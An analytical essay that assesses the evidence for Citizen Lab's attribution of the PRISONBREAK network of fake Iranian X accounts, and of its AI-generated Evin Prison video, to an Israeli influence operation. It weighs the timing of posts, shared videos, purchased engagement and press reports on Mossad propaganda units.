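The post numbers and the times from Human Rights Watch show that the video appeared during the bombing. The rest of the argument is open to challenge. A team without advance warning may have made the video quickly enough, or may have prepared it beforehand because it expected an attack on Evin. Someone outside the network may also have made it.

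### Whether an unwarned team had time

A team with no advance warning could have started work no earlier than 11:17, when the first bombs fell, which would have given it almost 49 minutes. It had heard about the attack by 11:52:36, when @kavehhhame posted about it, which would have left 13 minutes. The actual time would fall between the two, depending on how fast the news travelled.

Iran International's report on the strike was first time-stamped 12:01 Tehran time. Its editors updated the text later, so the original version may not have mentioned the gate. @kavehhhame posted more than eight minutes before that time, so the network didn't learn of the attack from this report. But it could have learned of it in other ways, because the explosions were in the capital and word was also coming out of the prison. At 12:13, hoseinrazzagh wrote that bombs had hit the prosecutor's office inside the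 compound, damaged the library in Ward 4 and injured some prisoners. In the account that Chamsai shared, Mohtadi says the men's wards were in contact with the outside from the very beginning. Iran had imposed a near-total internet blackout by 18 June, as Alimardani and Gregory recount, but some connections had returned by the 21st.

Fittarelli and colleagues report the first genuine-looking video they found on X, but not the first ordinary text post about the attack. The time of that post would help a great deal in judging whether the network knew of the attack in advance. If dozens of people in Tehran were writing about explosions at Evin by 11:30, the network could have learned of the attack from their posts. If nobody else mentioned the prison before the network did at 11:52, foreknowledge would be much harder to doubt. Anyone with bulk access to X data could search for these posts, and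 the researchers had such access through Clemson.

To make the clip, someone had to find a photograph of the gate, crop it (the original shows a wider view), run it through a generator and choose a usable result. They then had to add the camera label, remove the colour if the generator hadn't already done so, and post the clip. In mid-2025, commercial image-to-video services typically returned a clip of a few seconds within minutes, and a user could run several attempts at once. The low quality would also have saved time by hiding flaws that might otherwise have required another try. A practised editor could plausibly have finished well within 49 minutes. Thirteen minutes would have been tight, though probably not impossible for someone who made such clips every day.

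The network had been posting synthetic videos since the war began, and the strike came on a Monday morning, in the middle of its usual working hours. Farid told CBS News that recent advances had made realistic video easier to create and quick to share. Discussing another AI clip about the prison, Linvill of Clemson said the technology did nothing new but did it "cheaper, faster, and at greater scale". When he spoke to CBS, Linvill's team already knew that an account with signs of being fake had posted the gate video within minutes of the attack, but he said it was not clear who was behind the videos.

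Some details of the posts look more like improvisation than preparation. The network seems to have posted nothing about Evin for the first 35 minutes, although a forewarned team could have had material ready for the first bomb. @kavehhhame's post carried the hashtag of the previous three evenings' balcony protests and another that translates as "We don't forget", neither of which is specific to the prison. The network's depiction of the June explosion also had winter shrubs in the foreground, an error that a team with days to prepare might have noticed. These details are weak evidence, because forewarned operators might have known the day but not the hour, or might have waited for other reports to avoid giving themselves away, and plenty of well-prepared propaganda is careless.

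The choice of the gate is stronger evidence that the operators knew about the strike in advance. The video showed the main entrance blowing up, and Israel did destroy the main entrance. A team without advance warning would have had to hear about that particular hit within minutes, or guess. The gate would have been a reasonable guess, because it is the part of the prison that outsiders see and photograph, and it suits a campaign about opening the cells. Still, guessing correctly would have taken some luck, which a team that had seen or heard of the target list wouldn't have needed.

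The second video adds less evidence than Fittarelli and colleagues suggest. They count from the end of the bombing, which leaves 47 minutes for editing, but the editors could have started before the bombing ended. The network knew about the strike by 11:52:36 at the latest, so it had at least 73 minutes, and up to 108 if it learned of the strike immediately. The footage of abused detainees would also have suited any of the network's campaigns against the government, so the operators may well have already had it.

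How strongly the timing points to foreknowledge depends on how often an unwarned team would have posted as quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a forewarned team would post such a video within 49 minutes nine times out of ten. If an unwarned team would do so one time in twenty, the timing is 18 times more likely with foreknowledge than without. If an unwarned team would do so one time in three, the ratio falls to less than three. "Highly unlikely" implies something like one in twenty. Given how quickly these tools worked and how much practice the team had, one in three seems closer to the truth. If so, the speed of the video supports foreknowledge but is not enough to support the attribution without other evidence.

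### Expecting a strike on Evin

Even if the operators made the video before 23 June, they may not have known about the attack in advance. They could have made it because they thought an attack was likely, then held it until one happened.

Many people in Tehran were already worried about Evin Prison, which stood at the edge of an area that Israel had told residents to leave the week before. Christou (2025) reported in the Guardian that when Mehraveh Khandan heard the evacuation order, she thought first of her father, the activist Reza Khandan, who was held in Evin. Prisoners' families had also called repeatedly for their release since the Israeli strikes began, according to Iran International, and on 16 June the imprisoned journalist Reza Valizadeh said that political prisoners had petitioned for conditional release.

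Mohtadi's account, written the day after the strike, goes further. He says that "they" had announced an attack on the entrance gate a few days earlier, and that he had passed the warning on. The preceding sentence is about Israel, but he doesn't say who made the announcement or where. If his memory is accurate, the idea of a strike on this gate was public before 23 June, and a propaganda team could have prepared a video of it without any secret source.

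This is one man's recollection, written in distress and known here from a Facebook repost. The warning could have been a rumour that happened to come true. It could also have started with someone who knew the plan, in which case the secret had leaked, perhaps deliberately. Mohtadi also suspected that part of the Iranian establishment had known in advance, pointing out that officials had suddenly cancelled all prisoners' leave on the day of the attack. That is weak evidence, since officials could have had many reasons to cancel leave in the second week of a war. A dated copy of his own earlier warning would be much more useful, because it would show what people were saying about the gate and when.

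However, expecting an attack on Evin does not by itself explain having a finished video of it. Israel was bombing many sites in Tehran, and a team that prepared a video for each plausible target would never have used most of them. The explanation is more plausible if the operators cared more about Evin than about other targets, as a network that wanted an uprising had good reason to. But the network's activity also matched the Israeli campaign in other ways, so the simpler explanation, that someone told the operators about the strike in advance, remains a serious possibility.

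### The Telegram channel

A more basic problem is that the clip may not have first appeared on X. In the days just after the strike, GetReal's forensic team traced the earliest version it could find to a channel on the messaging service Telegram. Taouk and Hair report that the channel, called "Iran Human Rights Society", posted it with the words "Now is the time to help the prisoners." In its July 2025 statement on the strike, Amnesty International also reported that the video first appeared on Persian-language Telegram channels, but said it could not trace the original source.

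Fittarelli and colleagues don't discuss this. They cite the same Amnesty statement for the time of the strikes, but not for its comments about the video. They treat @KarNiloufar as the first account to share the video, and they compare its post only with other posts on X.

Taouk and Hair don't give the time of the Telegram post or say who runs the channel, and no other known source does. The channel's name is little help, because several exile rights groups have similar names. GetReal's finding also depends on how thorough its search was. The company was looking for the origin of a viral clip within two days of the attack, and it may not have come across @KarNiloufar's post.

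If the Telegram post went up after 12:05:43, @KarNiloufar's post would still be the earliest known copy, and the foreknowledge argument would be neither stronger nor weaker.

If the Telegram post came first and people outside PRISONBREAK ran the channel, the argument loses its strongest evidence. @KarNiloufar could have seen the clip on Telegram, saved it and posted it to X within a minute or two, as any supporter of the cause might have done. Whoever made the video would have had even less than 49 minutes, which would strengthen the case that the maker had foreknowledge. But no known evidence would link the maker to PRISONBREAK, so the speed of the video would be very weak evidence of who ran the 53 accounts. The network would still have posted about the strike at 11:52 and released an edited video at 13:05, but a team with no warning could have done both.

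Alternatively, the same people may have run both the channel and the accounts. Covert operators often publish on several platforms, and a channel named after a human rights group would have been a useful place to post a clip before sharing it on X. In that case the argument would still hold, and an earlier Telegram post would strengthen it. There is weak evidence for this in @KarNiloufar's profile, which linked to a Telegram channel with the handle Womens1404 (1404 is the Iranian year that began in March 2025). Fittarelli and colleagues list the channel in their appendix but don't describe what it posted. A Telegram channel's handle can be quite different from its displayed name, so the handle alone doesn't show whether this was the channel GetReal found.

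The Telegram post's wording resembles what the network began telling people half an hour after the video appeared, but that is poor evidence of a shared operator, because many Iranians immediately connected the bombing with freeing the prisoners. Alimardani and Gregory describe a man in Tehran who sent WITNESS a real video of smoke over the prison that day, filmed from a nearby apartment, with the message "They are trying to open Evin."

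Telegram displays the time of every post in a public channel, so a single archived copy of the "Iran Human Rights Society" post would show whether it came before @KarNiloufar's.

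## The pro-Israel account and the Israeli minister who shared the video

The accounts' habits and their speed on 23 June are only indirect evidence of an Israeli operator. Two other findings connect the network with people who openly took Israel's side. An X account called @TelAviv_Tehran posted some of the same videos as the network and was reposted by some of the same accounts. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, posted the Evin video about an hour after the network did.

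@TelAviv_Tehran joined X in May 2025, the month before the war. Its posts promote friendship between Israelis and Iranians, present Iranians purely as victims of their government and call on them to revolt. Its presenter is "Sarina", supposedly a reporter from Iran, whose face and speech are entirely AI-generated. Whoever runs the account has acknowledged this in a post. Other videos show an animated Khamenei in hiding or in a prison cell.

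Sarina may have appeared in the press without being named. In June 2025 CBS News described a clip of an AI-generated woman reporting from outside the burning prison. Linvill called the clip a "perfect example" of a coordinated network using AI to reach more people. The New York Times' *Israel and Iran Usher In New Era of Psychological Warfare* (2025) mentions an AI-generated woman whose Persian messages portrayed life in Tehran as normal when most residents had left. The article describes the X accounts that spread such messages as "attributed to Israel" but doesn't state who attributed them or why.

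Fittarelli and colleagues list @TelAviv_Tehran as a suspected account, separate from the 53, and conclude with medium confidence that it and the network were at least partly coordinated. They acknowledge that it differs from the network in some of its behaviour and in its email address, which seems to be a Gmail address. It was also created about two years after most of the 53 accounts. The most obvious difference is that its name advertises a connection with Israel, while the PRISONBREAK accounts posed as ordinary Iranians with no foreign ties.

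### Reposts from the same accounts

Some firms sell reposts and likes from accounts they run for this purpose. Fittarelli and colleagues call this purchased engagement, and they looked for it in one @TelAviv_Tehran post with 163 reposts. X limits how many reposting accounts a user can see, so they could examine only 83. They judged that 70 of these were purchased engagement accounts. All 70 had also shared at least one PRISONBREAK post.

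Two customers who had never heard of each other could produce a perfect overlap by using the same seller, so the overlap doesn't prove a close relationship. Suppose a seller has 1,000 accounts and picks 100 of them at random for each order. If PRISONBREAK had placed 50 orders, the chance that a particular account had missed all of them would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the chance that all 70 accounts had shared at least one PRISONBREAK post would be about 70%. With only ten orders, each account would have had a 35% chance of missing them all, and a perfect overlap would be practically impossible unless the seller used the same group of accounts for both customers.

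The number of PRISONBREAK posts that these accounts promoted would therefore be useful, but Fittarelli and colleagues don't give it. They also don't report a comparison group. An investigator could take posts that the same 70 accounts had promoted for customers with no interest in Iran, find the other accounts that reposted them, and count how many of those had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. If nearly all of them had, the overlap would show only that the seller had many customers. The one engagement account that the researchers show as an example is called @Cryptogran51861, which very weakly suggests that its owner also had customers in the cryptocurrency business.

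The evidence has two smaller gaps. The researchers don't list their criteria for recognising purchased engagement accounts. If sharing PRISONBREAK posts was one of them, the overlap would partly result from how they identified the accounts. They also don't report whether the other 13 accounts had shared PRISONBREAK posts. If those 13 were real people and many of them had, ordinary readers would also have been engaging with both the pro-Israel account and PRISONBREAK.

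The overlap mainly supports the researchers' existing suspicion that someone paid to promote PRISONBREAK's posts. It is also some evidence of a link with @TelAviv_Tehran, because two unrelated operations with the same cause would not necessarily pick the same seller. That evidence is stronger if hundreds of sellers compete for this business, but very weak if one cheap service dominates.

### The burning prison

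At 12:09:01 Tehran time on 23 June, nine minutes before the bombing ended, @TelAviv_Tehran posted an AI-generated video of Evin Prison on fire. Fittarelli and colleagues say this was four minutes after @KarNiloufar posted the Evin video. The post numbers, which encode the time of posting, give a gap of three minutes and 19 seconds.

This is probably the best evidence that the two were coordinated. Many accounts must have posted about the prison then, but few can have posted a synthetic video of it. On the other hand, @TelAviv_Tehran routinely made AI videos and already had a presenter. A burning building is also an obvious thing to generate after an airstrike, and generating one doesn't require knowing which part of the prison the bombs had hit.

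The video supports the case for an Israeli operator if the account was coordinated with the network. If the account was independent and had no warning of the strike, the video weakens one part of that case, the argument that the network had foreknowledge. Somebody with no inside information would then have produced an AI video of the attack within 52 minutes of the first bomb, only slightly more slowly than the network did.

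The New York Times also reported that Persian posts had foreshadowed the attack and urged Iranians to free the prisoners "in the hours before" the bombing. Citizen Lab's later chronology of the Evin posts includes nothing from before the bombing. The Times didn't name the accounts or give the times of their posts, and a mistake over time zones could explain the discrepancy. If such posts exist, they would be far better evidence of foreknowledge than either AI video.

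### Five shared videos

Fittarelli and colleagues also list five items that both @TelAviv_Tehran and PRISONBREAK accounts posted:

- The Evin video.
- A parody of a scene from *Downfall*, the 2004 film about Hitler's last days, with Khamenei as Hitler and officers of the Revolutionary Guards as his generals.
- A montage of protests and executions, which ends by claiming that Iran is looking forward to "a brave, new leader".
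- An AI-generated video of a digital billboard about Iran's water crisis, supposedly filmed in Spain. The generated images appear on the front of the Cine Callao, a well-known cinema in Madrid.
- The fake music video of the three Iranian singers.

The researchers don't discuss who posted each item first, but the post numbers show the order. The times below are in Tehran time.

| Item | PRISONBREAK | @TelAviv_Tehran | Who was first |
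|---|---|---|---|
| Evin video | 23 June, 12:05 | 23 June, 14:31 | PRISONBREAK, by 2 hours 26 minutes |
| *Downfall* parody | 24 June, 19:20 | 24 June, 19:34 | PRISONBREAK, by 13 minutes |
| Protest montage | 25 June, 12:52 | 25 June, 12:46 | @TelAviv_Tehran, by 6 minutes |
| Madrid billboard | 14 August, 12:31 | 13 August, 17:58 | @TelAviv_Tehran, by 18.5 hours |
| Singers' video | 14 August, 13:52 | 17 August, 12:14 | PRISONBREAK, by almost three days |

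For the singers' video, the researchers' list pairs @TelAviv_Tehran's post with a 20 August post by @hamidshahr6, which makes it look as if @TelAviv_Tehran posted it first. But elsewhere the researchers link to 14 August posts by two other PRISONBREAK accounts, and the table uses the earlier of these.

Sometimes @TelAviv_Tehran posted a video first and sometimes the network did, so one-way copying can't explain all the shared videos. The remaining explanations are that each copied the other, that both copied from another source, or that the same people supplied both. The short gaps between posts fit a common supplier well, since two teams that receive a file at about the same time would post it within minutes of each other, in either order. The gaps would also fit two accounts that followed the same busy Telegram channel.

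The Evin video adds almost nothing to the case for coordination. Sa'ar posted it 81 minutes before @TelAviv_Tehran did, so whoever ran the account could have copied it from him or from one of the many people who had shared it by then. The delay is slight evidence against close coordination. The account's operators already had their own video of the burning prison at 12:09, so they would presumably have wanted the clip of the exploding gate too, and a partner in the network could have sent it immediately.

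The PRISONBREAK account that posted the *Downfall* parody, @NPiruzi, has a listed joining date of 2025, which may be a typo. If the date is right, there is more reason to question whether the account belongs in the network, and one of the two short gaps depends on that account.

The singers' video is informative despite the long gap, because it had so few views on YouTube that whoever ran @TelAviv_Tehran is unlikely to have found it there by chance. They may have received it from the people who made it, or found it on X, where PRISONBREAK accounts had shared the link in discussion groups with more than 15,000 members in total. The second explanation requires only that whoever ran @TelAviv_Tehran was reading those groups.

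Copying could also explain the billboard video and the similar wording of the two captions. @KarNiloufar posted the video the day after @TelAviv_Tehran did, which left plenty of time to copy both.

The researchers present the five items as examples and don't say how many others they found, or how many videos each side posted in total. Five matches among a few dozen videos would be striking, but any two accounts with the same politics might have that many in common if they posted thousands. Tracing each video to its earliest copy, as GetReal tried to do for the Evin video, would also help. If the montage and the parody first appeared on a popular third account, the short gaps between the two sides' posts would be much weaker evidence of a link between them.

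In their comparison of suspects, Fittarelli and colleagues refer to the network's "explicit promotion" of a pro-Israeli account, @TelAviv_Tehran. The evidence they describe shows that the network and the account drew reposts from the same engagement accounts and posted some of the same videos, but not that any of the network's 53 accounts reposted, tagged or recommended @TelAviv_Tehran. Such posts would be easy to document if they exist, and harder to attribute to a shared seller.

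PRISONBREAK and @TelAviv_Tehran seem more likely than not to be connected in some way, and "medium confidence" is about right. The differences in registration and style point more to separate teams, perhaps with the same client or video supplier, than to a single team running everything. But even a proven connection would not directly link the network to the Israeli government, because nobody has publicly identified who runs @TelAviv_Tehran. A private Israeli citizen or an Iranian exile who supports Israel could have set up the account with ordinary consumer tools.

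### Gideon Sa'ar's post

Sa'ar, a minister in the Israeli government, posted the Evin video at 09:40:22 UTC (13:10 in Tehran), almost 65 minutes after @KarNiloufar did. His caption, which DW quotes in full, said that Israel had repeatedly warned Iran to stop targeting civilians and that Iran had continued that morning. It ended with "Our response: Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!").

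By 27 June, several fact-checkers had concluded that the video was probably fake, and CBS News reported that Israeli officials had not commented on its authenticity. Sa'ar had not retracted the post when Fittarelli and colleagues published their findings in October.

One reading is that Sa'ar or his staff got the video from the people who made it, or from an office working with them. Whether or not that is so, his post made the anonymous clip more credible by giving it a named, senior source. Taouk and Hair note that major news outlets included the footage in their reports after he had shared it. The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran’s notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges*, for example, presented the clip as the moment of the strike and cited Sa'ar's post.

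The other possibility is that the video fooled Sa'ar. He had less reason than a journalist to be suspicious, since he could be confident that Israel had bombed the prison. He posted about ten minutes before Defence Minister Israel Katz publicly confirmed the strike. The video also showed a clean hit on the gate of a hated prison, which an Israeli minister would have liked to see.

Other fakes favorable to Israel deceived Israelis during the same war. According to Ynetnews' *Fake missiles, phantom pilots and spoofed alerts*, Israeli journalists believed a video said to show members of Iran's elite fleeing by private jet, although Iran had closed its airspace and the footage dated from July 2023. Israeli news outlets also picked up an old clip that an X account had presented as showing Iranians celebrating the Israeli attacks. Foreign newsrooms' mistakes support this reading less than they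 seem to, because some of those newsrooms relied on Sa'ar.

The minister could have found the video in several places without help from its makers. Linvill told the New York Times that it appeared almost immediately on X and Telegram, and then spread through a coordinated network of inauthentic accounts. If that order is right, people outside the network may have been sharing the video from the start. Over an hour later, a minister's social media staff looking for footage of the strike could easily have found a copy.

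The second reading is more likely. A covert team would have taken a considerable risk by giving a fabricated video to a cabinet minister, whose posts reporters would check. Sa'ar's caption also doesn't repeat the network's main message. For half an hour the network had been telling people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates, but Sa'ar only celebrated the strike as a blow for freedom and as retaliation. His failure to retract the post doesn't favor either reading, because a minister who had known from the start that the video was fake would have left it up, and so might one who found out later and didn't want to draw attention to the mistake.

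The repost is therefore weak evidence about who ran the network. An Israeli minister might well have shared a dramatic video of an Israeli strike whether Israelis, Americans or Iranian exiles had made it. The repost would be much stronger evidence if his copy were, for example, sharper or longer than the ones in circulation, or lacked the marks of repeated compression, because that would suggest he had received it from someone close to the source. Fittarelli and colleagues don't report comparing the files.

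His post has nevertheless affected how others describe the video. Alimardani and Gregory, writing more than two months before Citizen Lab published its attribution, call it "the Israeli footage" and "the Israeli clip", but the only Israeli connection they give is that Sa'ar posted it. Because their description rests on the same post, it is not independent support for Citizen Lab's conclusion, though readers of both articles could easily take it that way.

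## Other evidence of Israeli influence campaigns aimed at Iran

Fittarelli and colleagues also argue that PRISONBREAK is consistent with other campaigns for regime change in Iran that ran at about the same time and that a press investigation had linked to Israeli government agencies. When they compare suspects, they treat this as a point that fits only Israel. They refer to these campaigns in the plural, but their footnote gives just one example, a report by the journalists Jack Poulson and Lee Fang. The Israeli press has since published better evidence.

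Evidence of other Israeli campaigns affects how likely it is that Israel ran PRISONBREAK, before considering the evidence from the 53 accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that this direct evidence is three times as likely if Israel ran the network as if somebody else did. A reader who started out 50% sure that Israel was responsible would end up 75% sure. A reader who started out 75% sure, because of Israel's record, would end up 90% sure. But that record would equally raise the odds that Israel ran any anonymous Persian-language network calling for revolt, including one that exiles actually ran. How much it should raise them depends on how closely the other campaigns resembled PRISONBREAK and how strong the evidence is that Israel ran them.

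### Advertisements for the Mossad

In September 2025, less than a month before Citizen Lab published its findings, *Digital Fragments Unveil Online Campaign to Flip Iranian Nuclear Scientists* (Fang and Poulson, 2025) described Persian-language advertisements seeking recruits for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Google's public advertiser records showed five of these advertisements, which had run in at least 19 countries. The registered advertiser was a production company belonging to Desi Banks, an Atlanta comedian with no public record of commenting on the Middle East.

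According to Poulson's own copy of the article, one advertisement ran during the June war and linked directly to the Persian-language recruitment form on the Mossad's official website. Another, which Citizen Lab quotes, showed an infant and promised a video about the child's future. Clicking on it opened a Google form with the crossed flags of Iran and Israel, a declaration that the regime's last days were near, and a request for an anonymous Gmail address. That advertisement last ran on 7 June, six days before the war.

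The form also promoted Blue Message, a campaign on Telegram and X that called itself a recruitment centre for employees of Iran's security and intelligence agencies. Blue Message had been posting on Telegram since June 2024. In January 2025 it released a nearly two-minute film about an Iranian nuclear engineer who defects to Israel to give his newborn child a better life.

The evidence that Israel was behind this is good but circumstantial. Anybody can buy an advertisement that links to the Mossad's website, and Fang and Poulson acknowledge that attribution is difficult. It seems unlikely that Blue Message was the Iranian trap some X users suspected, because the wartime advertisement and a Blue Message post of 18 June both sent volunteers to the Mossad's real contact form, where Iranian officers could not simply collect their names. A wealthy private supporter of Israel could have paid for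 the campaign, but the Mossad had a more obvious use for the recruits.

In January 2026, Poulson reported in *Google suspends ad account linked to Atlanta influencer* that Google had suspended the comedian's advertising account for breaking its policies, without specifying which ones. Google had also deleted the advertisements from its public records, which made them harder to check. It said this was standard practice for suspended accounts. Banks then denied any knowledge of the advertisements. If he was telling the truth, somebody else was advertising in his company's name. An intelligence service might do that to hide its involvement, but so might anyone else who wanted to stay anonymous.

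Citizen Lab's description is somewhat firmer than its source. Fittarelli and colleagues refer to efforts "attributed to Israeli government agencies", while Fang and Poulson call the advertising an "apparent Israeli intelligence operation".

The advertising was also very different from PRISONBREAK. It asked officials, nuclear workers and their families to contact Israel privately. Some ads were deceptive, including offers of jobs at apparently fictitious consulting firms, but Blue Message openly sided with Israel. The PRISONBREAK accounts addressed the general public and hid any foreign connection. Both the advertising and PRISONBREAK told Iranians that the government would soon fall, as many of its opponents do.

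Poulson's article mentions another Israeli operation, with firmer evidence. In a recording from 13 June 2025 obtained by The Washington Post, an Israeli operative told an Iranian general that he had 12 hours to escape with his wife and child, and pressed him to make a video denouncing the government. Israel was therefore using psychological pressure against the Iranian leadership from the first day of the war. But threatening one general is very different from running a network of invented citizens, so neither example adds much support for attributing PRISONBREAK to Israel.

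### The campaign for Reza Pahlavi

A much closer parallel came to light on 3 October 2025, the day after the date on Citizen Lab's report. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz and its business paper, TheMarker, described a Persian-language campaign to promote Reza Pahlavi, son of the last Shah of Iran. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, summarised their investigation the next day. People with direct knowledge of the project said it had recruited native Persian speakers to run fake accounts on platforms such as X and Instagram, using AI tools to write messages and generate content. The campaign operated from Israel with money from a private body that receives Israeli government support.

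These sources are better placed than outside researchers to know who was responsible, because someone who worked on a campaign may know who hired and paid the staff. Posting times and profile pictures can't show that. But readers can't question anonymous sources or judge their motives. Some of the people involved also felt pressured to promote Gila Gamliel, a minister from Netanyahu's Likud party who had hosted Pahlavi in Israel in early 2023. Their resentment may have made them more willing to talk and perhaps less fair to their employer.

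The government's role is also less clear than some headlines suggest. The Greek newspaper To Vima calls the Israeli funding "indirect", which fits Dawn's account. A private body with state support might have run the campaign on the government's instructions or spent a general grant on a cause of its own. Dawn does not name the body, and its summary includes no reply from Gamliel, Pahlavi or the body itself. When reporters asked Pahlavi during the 2023 visit how people had responded to it, Dawn reports, he told them to look at social media, where "the answer is right before your eyes". Some of the responses there may have come from fake accounts, but Dawn gives no start date for the campaign, so it may not have begun by then.

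The table compares the campaign with PRISONBREAK.

| | PRISONBREAK | Pahlavi campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed identity | Ordinary Iranians | Ordinary Iranians |
| Main message | Revolt against the Islamic Republic | Return of the monarchy under Pahlavi |
| Use of AI | Fabricated and altered video | Messages and other content |
| Evidence about the operator | Timing, account behaviour and links to other accounts | People with direct knowledge of the project |
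| Suspected backer | An Israeli agency or its contractor | A private body with Israeli government support |

Dawn also reports that some of the accounts Citizen Lab exposed had used the hashtag #KingRezaPahlavi and shared Pahlavi's speeches. This is weak evidence that the same operator ran both campaigns, because Pahlavi has real supporters, and anyone imitating Iranian opponents of the government might copy their hashtags. Nobody has publicly shown that the two campaigns shared staff, an employer or funding. The reporters may be best placed to find out, because they could show the list of 53 usernames to their sources on the Pahlavi campaign.

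Some of the coverage treats the two campaigns as one. L'Orient Today's *Israel reportedly funded campaign to restore Tehran's monarchy* describes Citizen Lab's roughly fifty accounts as part of the Pahlavi campaign and attributes them to a private contractor with Israeli support. If that were correct, much of the uncertainty about PRISONBREAK would disappear. But Dawn presents Citizen Lab's network as a separate discovery, and Citizen Lab did not identify a contractor. L'Orient Today also states the link with @TelAviv_Tehran more firmly than Citizen Lab did. (Both newspapers mention AI-generated profile photos. Citizen Lab found most of the pictures on Pinterest. Dawn also dates the network's activation to early 2024, a year too early.)

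The difference in message could mean that the campaigns had different owners, or that one owner was addressing different audiences. An organiser who wanted a broad uprising would have had good reason to keep Pahlavi in the background. Raz Zimmt, of the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, said that Iranians want change but that restoring the monarchy is not a popular demand. He thought promoting Pahlavi was a mistake because it supported Khamenei's claim that Israel and the United States want to turn Iran back into a client monarchy.

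The Pahlavi campaign was a contemporary Israeli operation that used fake Iranian personas, paid Persian speakers and AI, which makes it more likely that PRISONBREAK also came from Israel. But it also suggests that a private organisation with its own political aims and some public money might have run the 53 accounts without instructions from any agency. That fits poorly with Citizen Lab's description of a closely supervised contractor. Such an organisation would also have been much less likely to know in advance that Israel was going to bomb Evin Prison, so the more convincing the argument for foreknowledge is, the less suitable the Pahlavi campaign is as a model for PRISONBREAK.

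### The Mossad's influence branch

In May 2026 the founder of a Mossad unit for influence operations described its work in the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom. *Secret Mossad branch revealed* (Ilnai, 2026) identifies him only as "O.", a 51-year-old who has served in the Mossad since 2003. He set up the branch in 2021 under David Barnea, then the agency's new director, and led it until about three months before the interview. Before 2021 the Mossad had only a smaller psychological warfare division, which mainly ran operations against individuals.

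O. began by meeting advertising professionals, journalists and political campaigners. He then created a department to study public opinion and media trends in Iran, partly through polls inside the country. The branch's mandate covered only Iran and Lebanon.

One of its early operations used a genuine photograph. In November 2022, the opposition outlet Iran International published a picture of Rostam Ghasemi, an Iranian minister, embracing a woman who was not his wife and was not wearing a hijab. It appeared during the protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, whom the morality police had arrested over her hijab. Ghasemi resigned within days. Ilnai reports that the Mossad had held the photo since 2011 and was behind the leak. O. says that exposing an official's past can remove him from his job far more cheaply than an assassination would.

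The passage closest to PRISONBREAK is Ilnai's own description of a "poison machine" that the branch prepared and the Mossad operates on social media, using fictitious accounts to spread information meant to destabilise the regime. An unnamed source who knows the system well uses the same phrase and jokes that every politician would want one. O. talks about using social networks and "exposure channels" to tell Iranians things their government wants to hide, but his quoted remarks do not mention fake accounts. Ilnai also reports, without quoting O., that the Mossad recruited online influencers and used AI to create others.

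Ilnai connects the poison machine with Roaring Lion, the Israeli operation that began in February 2026 (the June 2025 war was called Rising Lion). *Mossad's Iran regime-change gamble reaches its moment of truth* (Ilnai, 2026), a follow-up commentary by the same reporter published on 11 June, makes the same connection and dates the construction of this infrastructure to the months before Roaring Lion. It adds no new source for the fake accounts. Neither article mentions PRISONBREAK or the bombing of Evin Prison.

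It is difficult to equate the poison machine with the 53 accounts because they were already active in January 2025, more than a year before Roaring Lion. But Ilnai writes that the branch "accelerated" its work after the June war, so some of the infrastructure must have existed earlier. PRISONBREAK could have been an early part of the system, a separate project of the same branch, or someone else's work.

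Ilnai also writes that regime change was not one of the Mossad's objectives in the June war. This is slight evidence against the Mossad as PRISONBREAK's operator, since the accounts were calling for regime change. Another Israeli body could still have run the network, and so could the Mossad's influence branch, whose staff had been trying to persuade the rest of the agency that overthrowing the regime was possible. O. recalls that when he took the job, people in the Mossad were not allowed to say the words "regime change".

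O. does take responsibility for one operation from June 2025. In the first hours of the Israeli attack on 13 June, news outlets received blurred photos of Mossad agents with missile systems inside Iran. "My branch distributed those photos," he told Ilnai. He says the aim was to damage the regime's all-knowing image, because fear of the regime was keeping unhappy Iranians from protesting.

The interview is most useful as evidence that an Israeli agency had a unit for influencing the Iranian public, and that this unit timed a release to coincide with airstrikes on 13 June. PRISONBREAK did something similar ten days later at Evin. Recalling the preparations for Roaring Lion, O. says more generally that military strikes make influence work more powerful, and that influence work can amplify the strikes and call for an uprising. The agent photos were real, according to O., and went out through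 the news media, so they aren't evidence that the unit was also fabricating videos in June 2025.

### Reasons to doubt the Mossad's account

An intelligence agency may exaggerate its achievements, and the Mossad had a particular reason to do so in May 2026. Roaring Lion had not brought down the Iranian government, and critics were blaming the agency and Barnea, who was due to step down the following Monday. O. was defending his own record when he called the operation "a very great success" and predicted that the regime would still fall. Stories of fake accounts and hidden agents can also hurt the Iranian government by making its officials suspicious of one another.

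According to one story, Israel considered the former president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad as a future leader of Iran. Ahmadinejad's office has denied the story. The analyst Babak Dorbeiki told DW in July 2026 that publishing such a story might itself serve an intelligence purpose by advertising Israel's reach, whether or not every detail was correct.

Barnea has since given a different explanation for publicising the agents in June 2025. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Экс-глава "Мосада" рассказал, зачем были опубликованы кадры работы израильских агентов в Иране* (2026), he told a conference on 22 October 2026 that the Mossad had released footage of the agents to protect them. It hoped that Iran would arrest too many people to identify the real agents and would eventually let everyone go. He said that this had worked, and that Iran had detained 21,000 people on the second day of the war. Reuters reported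 in August 2025, citing an Iranian police spokesman, that 21,000 was the total for all twelve days.

Barnea and O., both senior officials, gave different reasons for the same publicity effort. Both reasons could be true, since one release can serve two purposes, but one of the officials appears to have inflated the effort's effect. Their general claim that the Mossad ran influence operations against Iran is easier to believe than their accounts of why it ran them or how well they worked. The branch's existence fits the agency's other known activities, and O. gave specific examples. The poison machine has less support, because it rests on Ilnai's reporting and one anonymous source.

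Even allowing for boasting, the interview is stronger evidence of Israeli responsibility than the recruitment advertisements. It describes an Israeli agency with the staff, motive and experience to run a network like PRISONBREAK, all of which Citizen Lab could only infer in October 2025. But O. has not said his branch ran the 53 accounts, and the articles include no usernames, contractor or email domain linking the accounts to it.

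### Supposed Iranians in the Israeli election

Reports from autumn 2026 describe fake Iranian accounts aimed at a different audience, Israelis. *هاآرتص*, from Radio Farda, the Persian service of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, summarises a Haaretz investigation into a network of these accounts that encouraged Israelis to support Netanyahu on election day. *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections*, published by Iranian state broadcaster Press TV on 7 November 2026, counts hundreds of accounts and apparently draws on the same investigation. Press TV has an interest in portraying opponents of the Iranian government as Israeli inventions, so its coverage adds no independent support.

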